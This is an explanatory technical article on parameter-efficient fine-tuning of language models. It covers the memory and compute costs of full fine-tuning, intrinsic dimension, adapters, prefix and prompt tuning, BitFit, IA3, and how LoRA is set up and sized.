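# Parameter-efficient fine-tuning: adapters, prefix tuning, prompt tuning, LoRA and their successors

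## What full fine-tuning costs and what can be saved

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is a family of methods for adapting a large pretrained neural network to a new task by training a small set of parameters and leaving the rest unchanged. A network's parameters are the numbers, mostly entries in large matrices, that determine what it computes. Full fine-tuning is training that can change all of them.

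PEFT developed alongside language models because those models grew faster than the hardware. Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) note in *Scaling Down to Scale Up* that the largest transformer of October 2018, BERT Large, had about 350 million parameters. Its documentation listed a maximum batch size of zero for fine-tuning on 512-token texts with a 12 GB graphics processor (GPU). Over the next five years, publicly available models grew 500-fold, while the memory of a single GPU grew less than tenfold.

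### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes text amounting to tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) for the leading models of 2025, and each training step adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Post-training then uses far less data to turn the result into an assistant, a programmer or a specialist. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that the weights amount to a terabit, while the data behind the update may amount to only a gigabit or a megabit. The model from which an adaptation starts is called its base model, even if it has already had some post-training.

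Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a prompt x and a good answer y. It lowers the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), summed over the answer's tokens, which is small when the model gives each token a high probability. In reinforcement learning the model writes the answers itself, usually several per prompt, and a program or a second model scores each with a reward R, which for a mathematics problem can be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The common policy-gradient methods then move the parameters in the direction Σ ∇log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) · R(y), which makes the tokens of high-reward answers more probable. The reward provides a single number per answer, while a supervised answer provides information in each of perhaps thousands of tokens, and this difference affects how few parameters are enough to adapt the model.

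### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Each token passes through the layers as a vector of width h. Each layer has two main blocks.

The attention block lets tokens exchange information. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of the number of dimensions in each, measures how relevant the other token is. A softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the block uses them to take a weighted average of the values. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps that average back into the residual stream.

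The feed-forward block processes each token separately. One matrix projects the token's vector up to a larger width (commonly 4h), a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and another matrix projects the result back down. Llama-family models have a third feed-forward matrix, the gate, so each layer has seven matrices instead of six.

The layer also has much smaller parts around these blocks. Layer normalization brings each vector to a standard scale and then multiplies it by trained factors. Biases are trained vectors that the layer adds after a matrix multiplication. A residual connection adds the input of each block to its output and has no parameters.

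Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a 2025 training manual, gives 12h² + 13h parameters per layer for a simple transformer of width h. The attention matrices contribute 4h² and the feed-forward matrices 8h², while the biases and normalization parameters make up the 13h. At a width of 4,096, each layer has about 201 million matrix entries and 53,000 other parameters, which are less than 0.03% of the total. Almost all the resources that full fine-tuning requires are therefore due to the matrices.

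### The memory budget for 8 billion parameters

A training step has three parts. The forward pass runs a batch of text through the model and measures the loss. The backward pass works from the loss back towards the input to compute the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The optimizer then updates the parameters. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for every parameter, of its gradient and its squared gradient, and uses them to set the size of each update.

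In *ZeRO*, the paper that introduced a widely used way of splitting training across GPUs, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculated how much memory all this takes. For a model of 8 billion parameters, their accounting gives the following figures.

| Held in GPU memory | Bytes per parameter | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
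| High-precision copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

The high-precision copy is needed because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number, so training on 16-bit weights alone can stall. Running the same model takes only the 16 GB in the top row. An H100, a standard data-center GPU, has 80 GB, which is enough to run several copies of the model but not to fully fine-tune one. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026), for example, still uses the rule of 16 GB per billion parameters.

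Some of the assumptions behind this figure err on the low side. Software that accumulates gradients in 32 bits, as Hugging Face's does for stability, needs 20 bytes per parameter, or 160 GB. The figure also leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass stores for the backward pass. Hugging Face estimates their size in bytes as L · s · b · h · (34 + 5as/h), where L is the number of layers, s the number of tokens per text, b the number of texts per batch, h the model's width and a the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention computation). For a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32 heads, like Llama 3.1 8B, a single text of 2,048 tokens needs about 31 GB. Most of that comes from the term that grows with the square of the text's length. Current software usually removes this term by recomputing the attention scores in the backward pass instead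 of storing them, which leaves about 9 GB. Both numbers grow in proportion to the batch size. Working buffers and fragmented memory add to the total. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw very large runs fail with over 30 percent of memory still free, because no single free block was large enough.

*FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured peak memory of 175 GiB (188 GB) for full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B, about 60 GB above the budget of 16 bytes per parameter.

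Other assumptions make the estimate too high, since training doesn't require Adam in 32 bits. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues cut the budget to 7 bytes per parameter and the measured peak to 113 GiB by storing the optimizer's averages in 8 bits and trimming the weights and gradients, with no measurable loss of quality in their tests. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning neither of Adam's averages improved results, and dropping both would save 64 GB on an 8-billion-parameter model. The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) notes that such savings can make full fine-tuning possible where only PEFT was before. Memory is therefore a weaker argument for PEFT than the 16-byte rule suggests, though 113 GiB is still more than one H100 holds.

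### Four costs, not one

Besides training memory, adapting a model takes training compute and storage for each task, and it can slow the finished model. Full fine-tuning takes a lot of storage because every task produces a complete new set of weights, which is 16 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model. A checkpoint from which Adam can resume training takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 96 GB. A PEFT method needs to save only the parameters it trained, in an adapter file that is used with the base model. A fully fine-tuned model has the same shape as the base model and runs exactly as fast. A PEFT method can at best match that speed, and several are slower.

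A method can save one resource without saving another, so Lialin and colleagues score some thirty methods separately on disk space, memory, backpropagation and inference. DiffPruning, for example, changes about 0.5 percent of a model's parameters, so its stored file is small. But to find them, it trains twice as many parameters as the model has, which makes the training run larger than full fine-tuning.

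Of the resources that fine-tuning uses, compute depends least on the number of trained parameters. For a weight matrix W and an input vector x, the forward pass computes y = Wx. The backward pass receives the gradient ȳ with respect to y and computes Wᵀȳ, which it passes to the layers below, and ȳxᵀ, which is the gradient for W. These three operations take about the same number of multiplications, and freezing W removes only the last. Wx is still needed for the prediction, and Wᵀȳ is still needed to compute gradients for any trained parameters in lower layers. Thinking Machines calculates that two thirds of the arithmetic therefore remains, plus a little for the new parameters, so a method that trains a thousandth of the parameters saves about a third of the compute per step. The proportion saved is smaller for long texts, because the calculation leaves out attention's comparison of tokens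 with one another, which has no weights to freeze.

PEFT can save some training time in other ways. The optimizer updates fewer parameters, and GPUs that share a training run exchange far fewer gradients. The backward pass can also stop at the lowest trained parameter, so training only the top few layers, arguably the earliest form of PEFT, skips most of that pass. Methods that place parameters throughout the model, or in front of its input, cannot save time this way.

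The same chain of dependence limits the saving on activations. Sung, Cho and Bansal (2022) point out in *LST* that the backward pass uses two sets of stored values of about equal size, the inputs to each trained matrix and the slopes of the nonlinear functions. Freezing the matrices removes the need to store the inputs but not the slopes, so this part of memory falls by half at most. In their experiments on T5 language models, existing PEFT methods used only 26 percent less memory than full fine-tuning. That figure is low for today's larger models, because their main test model, T5-base, has only about 220 million parameters, and activations take up a large share of memory in a model of that size. With 8 billion parameters, the larger saving comes from the 112 GB taken up by Adam's stored values, the gradients and the high-precision copy of the weights, almost all of which freezing removes.

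Sung and colleagues moved the trained parameters out of the model and into a small side network, which reads the frozen model's activations and makes the prediction. Because the gradient flows only through the side network, this saved 69 percent of the memory used in full fine-tuning. Few researchers have taken up the approach. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) also reports savings, of about half of peak memory, and describes the approach as under-explored.

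### Why a few parameters might be enough

These savings are worthwhile only if a small set of parameters can hold what a model learns in fine-tuning. The main reason to expect that it can is work on intrinsic dimension, a measure that Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018).

Let θ₀ be all D parameters of the base model. Training updates only a vector z with d entries, and the model's parameters are θ = θ₀ + Pz, where P is a fixed random projection from d dimensions to D. Setting z = 0 gives the base model, and training can move only within a random d-dimensional slice of the full space. Training is repeated with different values of d, and the intrinsic dimension, d₉₀, is the smallest d that reaches 90 percent of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning reaches 85 percent accuracy, for example, d₉₀ is the smallest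 d that reaches 76.5 percent.

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied this method to pretrained language models, adding one trained scaling factor per layer. For RoBERTa-Large, a successor of BERT with some 355 million parameters, d₉₀ was 207 on a paraphrase recognition task with about 3,700 training examples and 774 on a duplicate question recognition task with 363,000. The smaller and less thoroughly pretrained BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 dimensions on the same tasks. They also pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch, measured it every 10,000 steps, and found that d₉₀ fell on all six tasks as pretraining went on. Across models from several developers, larger ones tended to need fewer dimensions. They interpret these results to mean that pretraining builds a kind of compression scheme for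 language tasks, and that a better scheme shortens the description each task requires.

A random projection is a crude method, so the true minimum is probably lower than these numbers. The threshold is also lenient, because both tasks have yes-or-no answers and 90 percent of a good score is not so far above guessing. The procedure is not a practical way to save memory either, since P spreads z over every weight and training has to handle the full gradient. Lialin and colleagues credit it with saving disk space but not memory. According to *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), random projections are also hard to optimize in larger models.

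Later work chose the directions better and applied the idea to models that write out solutions. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7.6 billion parameters. They changed each weight matrix along fixed directions, set partly by the matrix itself and partly at random, and trained only a few coefficients that the layers shared. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2 with 196. Full fine-tuning reached 55.2, although that figure and the starting score come from another group's experiments.

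Supervised training worked much less well at this scale. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, training 13 parameters gave 91 percent accuracy with reinforcement learning and 83 percent with supervised examples. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the model having to learn every detail of a written-out answer, relevant or not, whereas a reward provides only about one bit of information about what worked.

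Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge of mathematics was already in the model's weights and that training the 13 parameters mostly changed its style, for instance towards longer answers. The result therefore doesn't establish that so few parameters can teach a model mathematics. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, possibly because Qwen's pretraining had included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics, so the results may not hold for other tasks.

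How much an adaptation has to store depends on the base model as well as the task. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compressed trained adapter files step by step and recorded the smallest size, in bits, that still kept 90 percent of the improvement on unseen data. More varied training data required more bits. The same datasets also required different numbers of bits in different base models, and a dataset that needed fewer bits than another in one model could need more in a different model. The task alone is therefore not enough to predict how many parameters to train.

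### Where the trainable parameters can go

Leaving aside hybrids, Lialin and colleagues divide the methods into three groups according to where the trained parameters go. The first group adds new parameters to the frozen model and trains only those. They can be small modules between the existing blocks, as in bottleneck adapters, or vectors that act like extra input, as in prompt tuning and prefix tuning. The second group trains a subset of the existing parameters in place, such as the biases in BitFit. The third group freezes the weight matrices and trains a compact representation of the change to each, such as the pair of thin matrices used in LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

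The choice mainly affects the speed of the finished model. Added modules and vectors normally stay in the computation and slow it down somewhat. Retrained biases replace the old ones, and a compact weight change can be added into the original matrices before use, so neither adds computation.

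## Adapters, prefix tuning, prompt tuning, BitFit and IA3

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers introduced five PEFT methods that later work still uses as reference points. Most of the original experiments used models that are tiny by 2026 standards, so the reported scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Bottleneck adapters

Cloud services receive new tasks from customers one after another. With this setting in mind, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) inserted two small modules into every layer of BERT in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*. One follows the attention block and the other follows the feed-forward block, in each case just before the residual connection adds the block's input back. If x is the output of the block, a vector with d entries, the module computes

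x + W₂ f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

W₁ projects x down to m entries, f is a nonlinear function, and W₂ projects the result back up to d entries. The x at the front is a skip connection. Both matrices start with random values close to zero, so at first the module passes x on almost unchanged and training begins from a model that behaves like the base model. Standard deviations of 0.01 or less for these starting values worked about equally well, while much larger ones lowered the scores.

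The two matrices have md entries each and the biases have m and d, so each module has 2md + d + m parameters. BERT-large has a width of d = 1,024. With m = 64, each module has 131,072 + 1,024 + 64 = 132,160 parameters, and the 48 modules in BERT-large's 24 layers have about 6.3 million in total, or 2 percent of the model. Houlsby and colleagues also retrained the layer normalization and gave each task its own output layer, as was usual with BERT.

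On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, adapters scored 80.0 and full fine-tuning 80.4. The 80.0 score used the best of three adapter widths (8, 64 or 256) for each task, and the adapters added an average of 3.6 percent to the model's parameters per task. With a width of 64 for every task, adapters scored 79.6. Full fine-tuning needs a separate copy of BERT for each of the nine tasks, whereas the base model and all its adapters together take up 1.3 times the space of one copy.

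Spreading the trained parameters through the model worked much better than concentrating them at the top. On MNLI, a GLUE task about whether one sentence follows from another, training only the top layer of the smaller BERT-base updated 9 million parameters and reached 77.8 percent accuracy. Adapters reached 83.7 percent with 2 million, close to the 84.4 percent of full fine-tuning. Some adapters mattered more than others. Removing the trained adapters from the lowest five layers barely affected the MNLI score, and some later designs use fewer adapters.

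The main weakness of adapters is that they slow inference. An adapter cannot be merged into the base weights, because a nonlinear function sits between its two matrices, and the GPU has to finish the preceding block before it can start on the adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) measured the delay on GPT-2 medium in *LoRA*, which introduced the method that later displaced adapters. For a single text of 128 tokens, a forward pass took 19.8 milliseconds without adapters and 25.8 with Houlsby's design, an increase of 30 percent. A leaner variant with one module per layer added 21 percent. For a batch of 32 texts of 512 tokens, the two designs added only 3 and 2 percent, partly because the larger batch kept the GPU busy and partly because this test used 0.5 million adapter parameters instead of 11 million. Still, adapters slow a service most when it answers one user at a time. Splitting a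 model across several GPUs makes the delay worse, because each extra module requires more communication between them.

### Prefix tuning

In 2020 GPT-3 showed that a large model can perform a new task without further training when its prompt contains an instruction and a few examples. The best wording is hard to find, though, because words are discrete, so gradient descent cannot adjust them. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) replaces the words with trained numbers. It adds a few positions in front of the text and directly trains the key and value of each position at every layer. The text's tokens attend to these positions as they would to earlier tokens.

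GPT-2 medium has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, so a prefix of five positions has 5 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 245,760 parameters, less than 0.1 percent of the model.

Training these numbers directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate, so Li and Liang trained a smaller table, with 512 numbers per position, and a feed-forward network that expanded each row into the 49,152 numbers the prefix needs. After training, they computed the prefix once, saved it and discarded the network. The method therefore trains far more parameters than the saved prefix contains. A single matrix from 512 to 49,152 values has 25 million entries, about a hundred times as many as the finished prefix.

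The prefix's starting values matter most when data is scarce. Random values gave low and erratic scores, while the activations that the model computes for real words did much better. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", worked best, but even an unrelated word like "elephant" was better than random values.

Li and Liang tested prefix tuning on three datasets in which the model turns structured data, such as a restaurant's name and price range, into a sentence. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with sentences written by people. When both methods were limited to 0.1 percent of the model's size, prefixes beat adapters by 4.1 points on average. Adapters are normally much larger, and at 3 percent they came within about a point of the prefixes on all three datasets.

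Prefix tuning also matched or beat full fine-tuning on these datasets. The gap was widest on topics absent from the training data, where prefix tuning scored 45.6 and full fine-tuning 27.7. Freezing the base model is probably the reason, since the larger adapters, which also freeze it, did even better, at 48.3. With GPT-2 large, prefix tuning scored 47.7 and full fine-tuning 43.1, a much smaller gap.

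Summarization was harder. Li and Liang tested it with BART, another language model, on XSUM, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. A prefix with 0.1 percent of BART's parameters scored 35.05 on ROUGE-L, a similar measure of overlap, while full fine-tuning scored 37.25. A prefix with 2 percent still scored only 36.05. Li and Liang point out that the articles were 17 times as long as the tables and that summarizing requires the model to pick out what matters. Lengthening the prefix helped up to about 10 positions for tables and 200 for summaries. Beyond that, the training loss kept falling but test scores got slightly worse, a sign of overfitting.

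### Prompt tuning

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) simplified the idea by training vectors only at the input, where the model normally represents each token by an embedding. The frozen layers compute everything else. A soft prompt of p such vectors has p × e parameters, where e is the embedding width. In the 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5, e is 4,096, so five vectors have 20,480 parameters. The main experiments used 100 vectors, or 409,600 parameters, less than 0.004 percent of the model.

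The experiments used SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and T5 models of five sizes. Prompt tuning fell short of full fine-tuning in the smaller models and matched it only at 11 billion parameters. The largest model also did well with a single trained vector, whereas most of the smaller ones needed about 20. Initializing the prompt with the embeddings of the possible answers worked best in small models, but random values did just as well at 11 billion parameters.

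Before tuning any prompts, Lester and colleagues trained all of T5's parameters for another 100,000 steps, a tenth of the original pretraining, to continue ordinary text. T5's original pretraining consists of filling gaps that special symbols mark in a text, so the model has never produced ordinary text. Full fine-tuning easily corrects this, but a soft prompt may not. Without the extra training, the mid-sized models scored zero on many tasks because they copied parts of the input or wrote nothing.

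Like prefixes, soft prompts sometimes transferred better than full fine-tuning. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, the prompt-tuned model scored 66.8 on textbook questions, compared with 54.3 for the fully fine-tuned model. But full fine-tuning was ahead by one or two points on two of the other five test sets.

In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) could not get reasonable accuracy from prompt tuning with a 3-billion-parameter relative of T5, and the validation score fluctuated wildly during training.

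### What a prefix can and cannot change

Most current language models use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. A soft prompt placed before the text therefore has the same keys and values at each layer whatever the text is. Saving those keys and values as a prefix gives exactly the same output, so a prefix can reproduce any soft prompt. Prefix tuning can also choose keys and values in the upper layers that no input vectors would produce. In T5, a fixed prefix can't reproduce every soft prompt this way, because the encoder lets tokens attend in both directions and the upper-layer representation of a soft prompt changes with the text. Lester and colleagues count this as an advantage over a fixed prefix.

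In 2023 Petrov, Torr and Bibi used this relation to study the limits of both methods in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* Take a single attention head and a prefix with one position. Without the prefix, token i gives weight aᵢⱼ to token j, and the head's output is tᵢ. With the prefix, token i gives it some weight αᵢ. Since the weights must sum to one, every other weight shrinks to (1 − αᵢ)aᵢⱼ, and the output becomes

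(1 − αᵢ)tᵢ + αᵢv

where v is the prefix's value vector. The ratio between the weights of any two tokens in the text stays the same. If a token attended most to one particular word before, no prefix can make it attend more to a different one. All the prefix can do is pull the output towards v, which is the same for every input, and the input affects only how strong the pull is. A longer prefix provides several such vectors to mix. Full fine-tuning can change the query and key matrices, and with them which tokens attend to which.

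Petrov and colleagues showed the consequences in small transformers. They trained a one-layer model to sort digits in ascending order with 91 percent accuracy, then tried to adapt it to descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85 percent and prefix tuning 0. They also trained a model on four tasks (sorting in either direction, and adding one or two to each digit) without telling it which task each input called for. A prefix could then select any of the four with at least 90 percent accuracy. In a 40-layer model trained on the same tasks, a prefix learned to combine sorting with adding one, at 93 percent accuracy. But it failed to learn to count how often each digit occurs, which no pretraining task had required. In a 4-layer model, a LoRA update with exactly as many parameters as a 12-position prefix learned to count with 92 percent accuracy while the prefix scored 0, so the number of parameters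 was not the obstacle.

The proof covers a single attention layer. In a deeper model, the pull towards v changes the next layer's input and can change attention there. Petrov and colleagues argue that this effect is limited too, but they leave open how far their results apply to large models. Other theoretical work has found related limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that prompt tuning cannot make a one-layer transformer with fixed weights memorize certain datasets whose two examples share a token. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), soft prompts consistently improved predictions but could not optimally adapt a model pretrained on coins of every possible bias to a mixture of two coins.

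These limits depend on the base model's weights. Petrov and colleagues themselves constructed transformers in which a single trained vector fully determines how the model maps one input token to one output token. Their follow-up, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), goes further, as its title says. In practice, prefixes and soft prompts are probably most useful when the base model already has the skills for a task and only needs to select or combine them. Large language models have many such skills, which would explain why these methods often work well despite their limits.

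### BitFit

*BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) trains only the model's biases, starting from their pretrained values, and the output layer for the task. It adds nothing to the model's layers. A standard transformer layer with hidden size h has 11h biases and 2h normalization scale factors, which stay frozen. BERT-large therefore has 24 × 11 × 1,024, or about 270,000, biases in its layers, which is 0.08 percent of the model's parameters.

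On GLUE's validation data, BitFit averaged 84.2 and full fine-tuning 84.1. On the test data it scored 80.9, compared with 81.1 for Houlsby's adapters and 81.8 for full fine-tuning. (These are plain averages over the tasks, so they are higher than the scores that Houlsby and colleagues reported for the same runs.)

BitFit compared best with full fine-tuning when there was little training data. It scored 73.2 to full fine-tuning's 71.9 on a task with 2,500 training examples, but 85.4 to 87.5 on one with 364,000. Ben-Zaken and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on increasingly large subsets of a single question-answering dataset.

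Training the biases also worked better than training an equally large random selection of parameters, with an average of 82.4 against 78.5 in BERT-base. Only the key biases did not change in training, because they have no effect on attention. Adding a vector b to every key adds the same number, the dot product of the query and b, to all of a token's attention scores, and the softmax cancels it out. Ben-Zaken and colleagues see BitFit's success as evidence that fine-tuning mostly brings out knowledge from pretraining, much as the work on intrinsic dimension suggests.

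BitFit has few or no biases left to train in many newer models, because their designers dropped them. Llama 3 has none in its attention and feed-forward blocks, and its normalization uses only scaling factors. Qwen2.5 kept biases for queries, keys and values, but Qwen3 removed those too.

### IA3

Liu and colleagues designed IA3 ("Infused Adapter by Inhibiting and Amplifying Inner Activations") to learn from a few dozen examples. It trains three vectors per layer, which multiply the attention keys, the attention values and the feed-forward block's inner activations entry by entry. In encoder-decoder models such as T5, it also trains vectors for the attention that connects the encoder and decoder. All entries start at one, so the model is unchanged at first.

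For L layers with keys, values and feed-forward activations of widths dₖ, dᵥ and d_ff, IA3 needs L(dₖ + dᵥ + d_ff) parameters. In T0, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 fine-tuned on many tasks, this comes to about a million parameters, or 4.2 MB. Multiplying each output of a matrix by a factor is the same as multiplying the corresponding row in advance, so the trained factors can be merged into the weights and need not slow the model down. However, each factor can only strengthen, weaken or reverse one existing feature, while a trained matrix can also mix features.

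Liu and colleagues compared IA3 with in-context learning, in which the model reads the examples as part of every prompt. They trained T0 on 20 to 70 examples per task, which took half an hour on one GPU and cost about $2. The trained model reached 72.4 percent accuracy on tasks that T0 had not seen before. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, reached 66.6 percent from examples in its prompt and used about a thousand times as much computation per answer.

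Much of this advantage came from the base model. T0 scored 66.9 percent with no examples or fine-tuning, slightly better than GPT-3. The training also used two extra loss terms that penalized wrong answers, and Liu and colleagues had pretrained the IA3 vectors on T0's original task mixture. A fairer test of IA3 itself used the 3-billion-parameter T0 and the same loss terms for every method. IA3 without pretrained vectors scored 64.6 percent, full fine-tuning scored 63.3 percent, and none of the nine other PEFT methods beat full fine-tuning. All the tasks required choosing among given answers, so the experiments did not measure how well IA3 works for generating text.

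### The methods at GPT-3 scale, and their use in 2026

Hu and colleagues compared four of these approaches on GPT-3. Their tests included WikiSQL, in which the model translates a question into a database query, and SAMSum, in which it summarizes a chat.

| Method | Trained parameters | WikiSQL, accuracy (%) | MNLI, accuracy (%) | SAMSum, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8 | 89.5 | 44.5 |
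| Bottleneck adapters | 40.1 million | 73.2 | 91.5 | 45.1 |
| Prefix at every layer | 20.2 million | 70.1 | 89.5 | 43.5 |
| BitFit | 14.2 million | 71.3 | 91.0 | 43.5 |
| Trained vectors at the input only | 3.2 million | 63.1 | 88.6 | 40.5 |

On GPT-3, vectors at the input came close to full fine-tuning on MNLI, where the model only chooses a label, but fell more than ten points short on WikiSQL. GPT-3 is 16 times as large as the model on which prompt tuning had matched full fine-tuning, so size alone does not close the gap. Scores also dropped sharply with more than 256 vectors at the input or 32 at every layer. Adapters roughly matched full fine-tuning, so the main argument against them is speed. These results come from the paper that introduced LoRA, a competing method. LoRA did at least as well as adapters and adds no delay once its weights are merged into the model's.

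By 2026 LoRA had replaced all five as the usual choice for large language models. Bottleneck adapters are now mostly a baseline in research. Theorists still study prompt tuning and prefix tuning, and Hugging Face's PEFT library supports both, along with IA3. These two methods are less useful in practice than in 2021, because current models follow written instructions well and anyone can edit those instructions without running any training. BitFit is the least usable of the five because current models have few or no biases to train. Reinforcement learning has revived interest in training very few parameters. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 in their experiments, but their method changes the weight matrices, as LoRA does.

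## Setting up and sizing LoRA

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted model then uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W turns a vector with k entries into one with d entries, A is an r × k matrix and B is d × r. The rank r is usually between 1 and 256, and the user sets the constant α before training.

For an input x, the layer computes Wx as before. The matrix A also reduces x to r numbers, B expands them to d entries, and the layer multiplies the result by α/r and adds it to Wx. This resembles a bottleneck adapter without the nonlinear function, placed beside the matrix instead of after the whole block. Because the update passes through only r numbers, it can change the output in at most r independent directions, while full fine-tuning of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can change it in all 4,096.

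Hu and colleagues start A with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training starts from exactly the base model. Only one of the two matrices can start at zero. If ȳ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for B is proportional to ȳ(Ax)ᵀ and the gradient for A to Bᵀȳxᵀ. With B at zero, the first step changes only B, and A starts to change once B is nonzero. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change.

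After training, the user can merge the update by computing W′ once and discarding A and B, so LoRA need not slow the model down.

### Parameters, memory and compute

LoRA trains r(d + k) parameters for each d × k matrix it adapts at rank r. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, and its rank-16 update has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters, or 0.8 percent as many. Llama 3.1 8B has seven matrices in each of its 32 layers. Its key and value matrices are smaller than its query matrix because each group of four query heads shares one set of keys and values.

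| Matrix | Shape (output × input) | Trained parameters at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 81,920 |
| Value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 81,920 |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Feed-forward gate | 14,336 × 4,096 | 294,912 |
| Feed-forward up | 14,336 × 4,096 | 294,912 |
| Feed-forward down | 4,096 × 14,336 | 294,912 |
| One layer | | 1,310,720 |
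| All 32 layers | | 41,943,040 |

These 42 million parameters are about 0.5 percent of the model. At 16 bytes each, including their optimizer values, they take 0.7 GB. With 16 GB for the frozen weights, the total is about 16.7 GB, compared with 128 GB for full fine-tuning. Both totals exclude activations.

Compute falls much less, because freezing W removes only one of three equally large operations. For one token and a square matrix of width N, the two that remain take N² multiplications each. LoRA adds all three operations for A and for B, at Nr multiplications each, so the total is 2N² + 6Nr. Divided by the 3N² of full fine-tuning, this gives

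2/3 + 2r/N

which is how Thinking Machines arrives at slightly more than two thirds. At a width of 4,096 the proportion is 67 percent for rank 16 and 79 percent for rank 256, and the saving disappears at a rank of about 680. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second per GPU with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, which is 25 percent less time per token.

### The GPT-3 experiments

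In the GPT-3 comparison that also included adapters and prefixes, LoRA with 4.7 million trainable parameters scored 73.4 on WikiSQL, 0.4 points below full fine-tuning. It scored 91.7 on MNLI and 45.9 on SAMSum, both more than a point above full fine-tuning. LoRA reduced training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

Rank hardly mattered in these tests. With LoRA on the query and value matrices, WikiSQL accuracy was 73.4 percent at rank 1 and 73.5 percent at rank 64, while repeated runs differed by about half a point. Hu and colleagues also compared a trained rank-4 update with the query matrix it modified. In the update's four directions, the original matrix had a strength of 0.32, compared with 21.67 in its own four strongest directions and 0.02 in random ones. The update had a strength of 6.91, so LoRA had amplified weak existing features about twentyfold.

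"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" warned that a small rank would not suffice for every task, for example one in a language the base model had not learned. The paper adapted only the attention matrices and left the feed-forward blocks to future work. Many users copied that choice, but later experiments suggest it was a poor one.

### Layers, learning rate and batch size

The most careful study of these settings is *LoRA Without Regret*, in which Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512. The study searched for the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately in every condition, because a comparison at one shared rate can favor whichever method that rate suits. For supervised training, it measured the loss instead of benchmark scores because the loss is less noisy.

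LoRA worked best when applied to all the weight matrices. Attention-only LoRA learned more slowly even on small datasets, and a higher rank did not make up for it. With about the same number of parameters, rank 256 on attention did worse than rank 128 on the feed-forward blocks. A possible explanation from Thinking Machines is that, in a short training run, the effect of one example on another depends roughly on the dot product of their gradients, and the layers with the most parameters contribute most to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the feed-forward matrices hold about 80 percent of the entries in each layer, so attention-only LoRA leaves out most of what drives full fine-tuning.

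The best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8, regardless of model width. The best factor seemed to be around 15 for runs of fewer than about 100 steps, since B starts at zero and changes to A have little effect until B has grown. The best rate also stayed roughly the same at different ranks. BA is a sum of r column-times-row products, and dividing by r averages them, so the first updates are about the same size at any rank.

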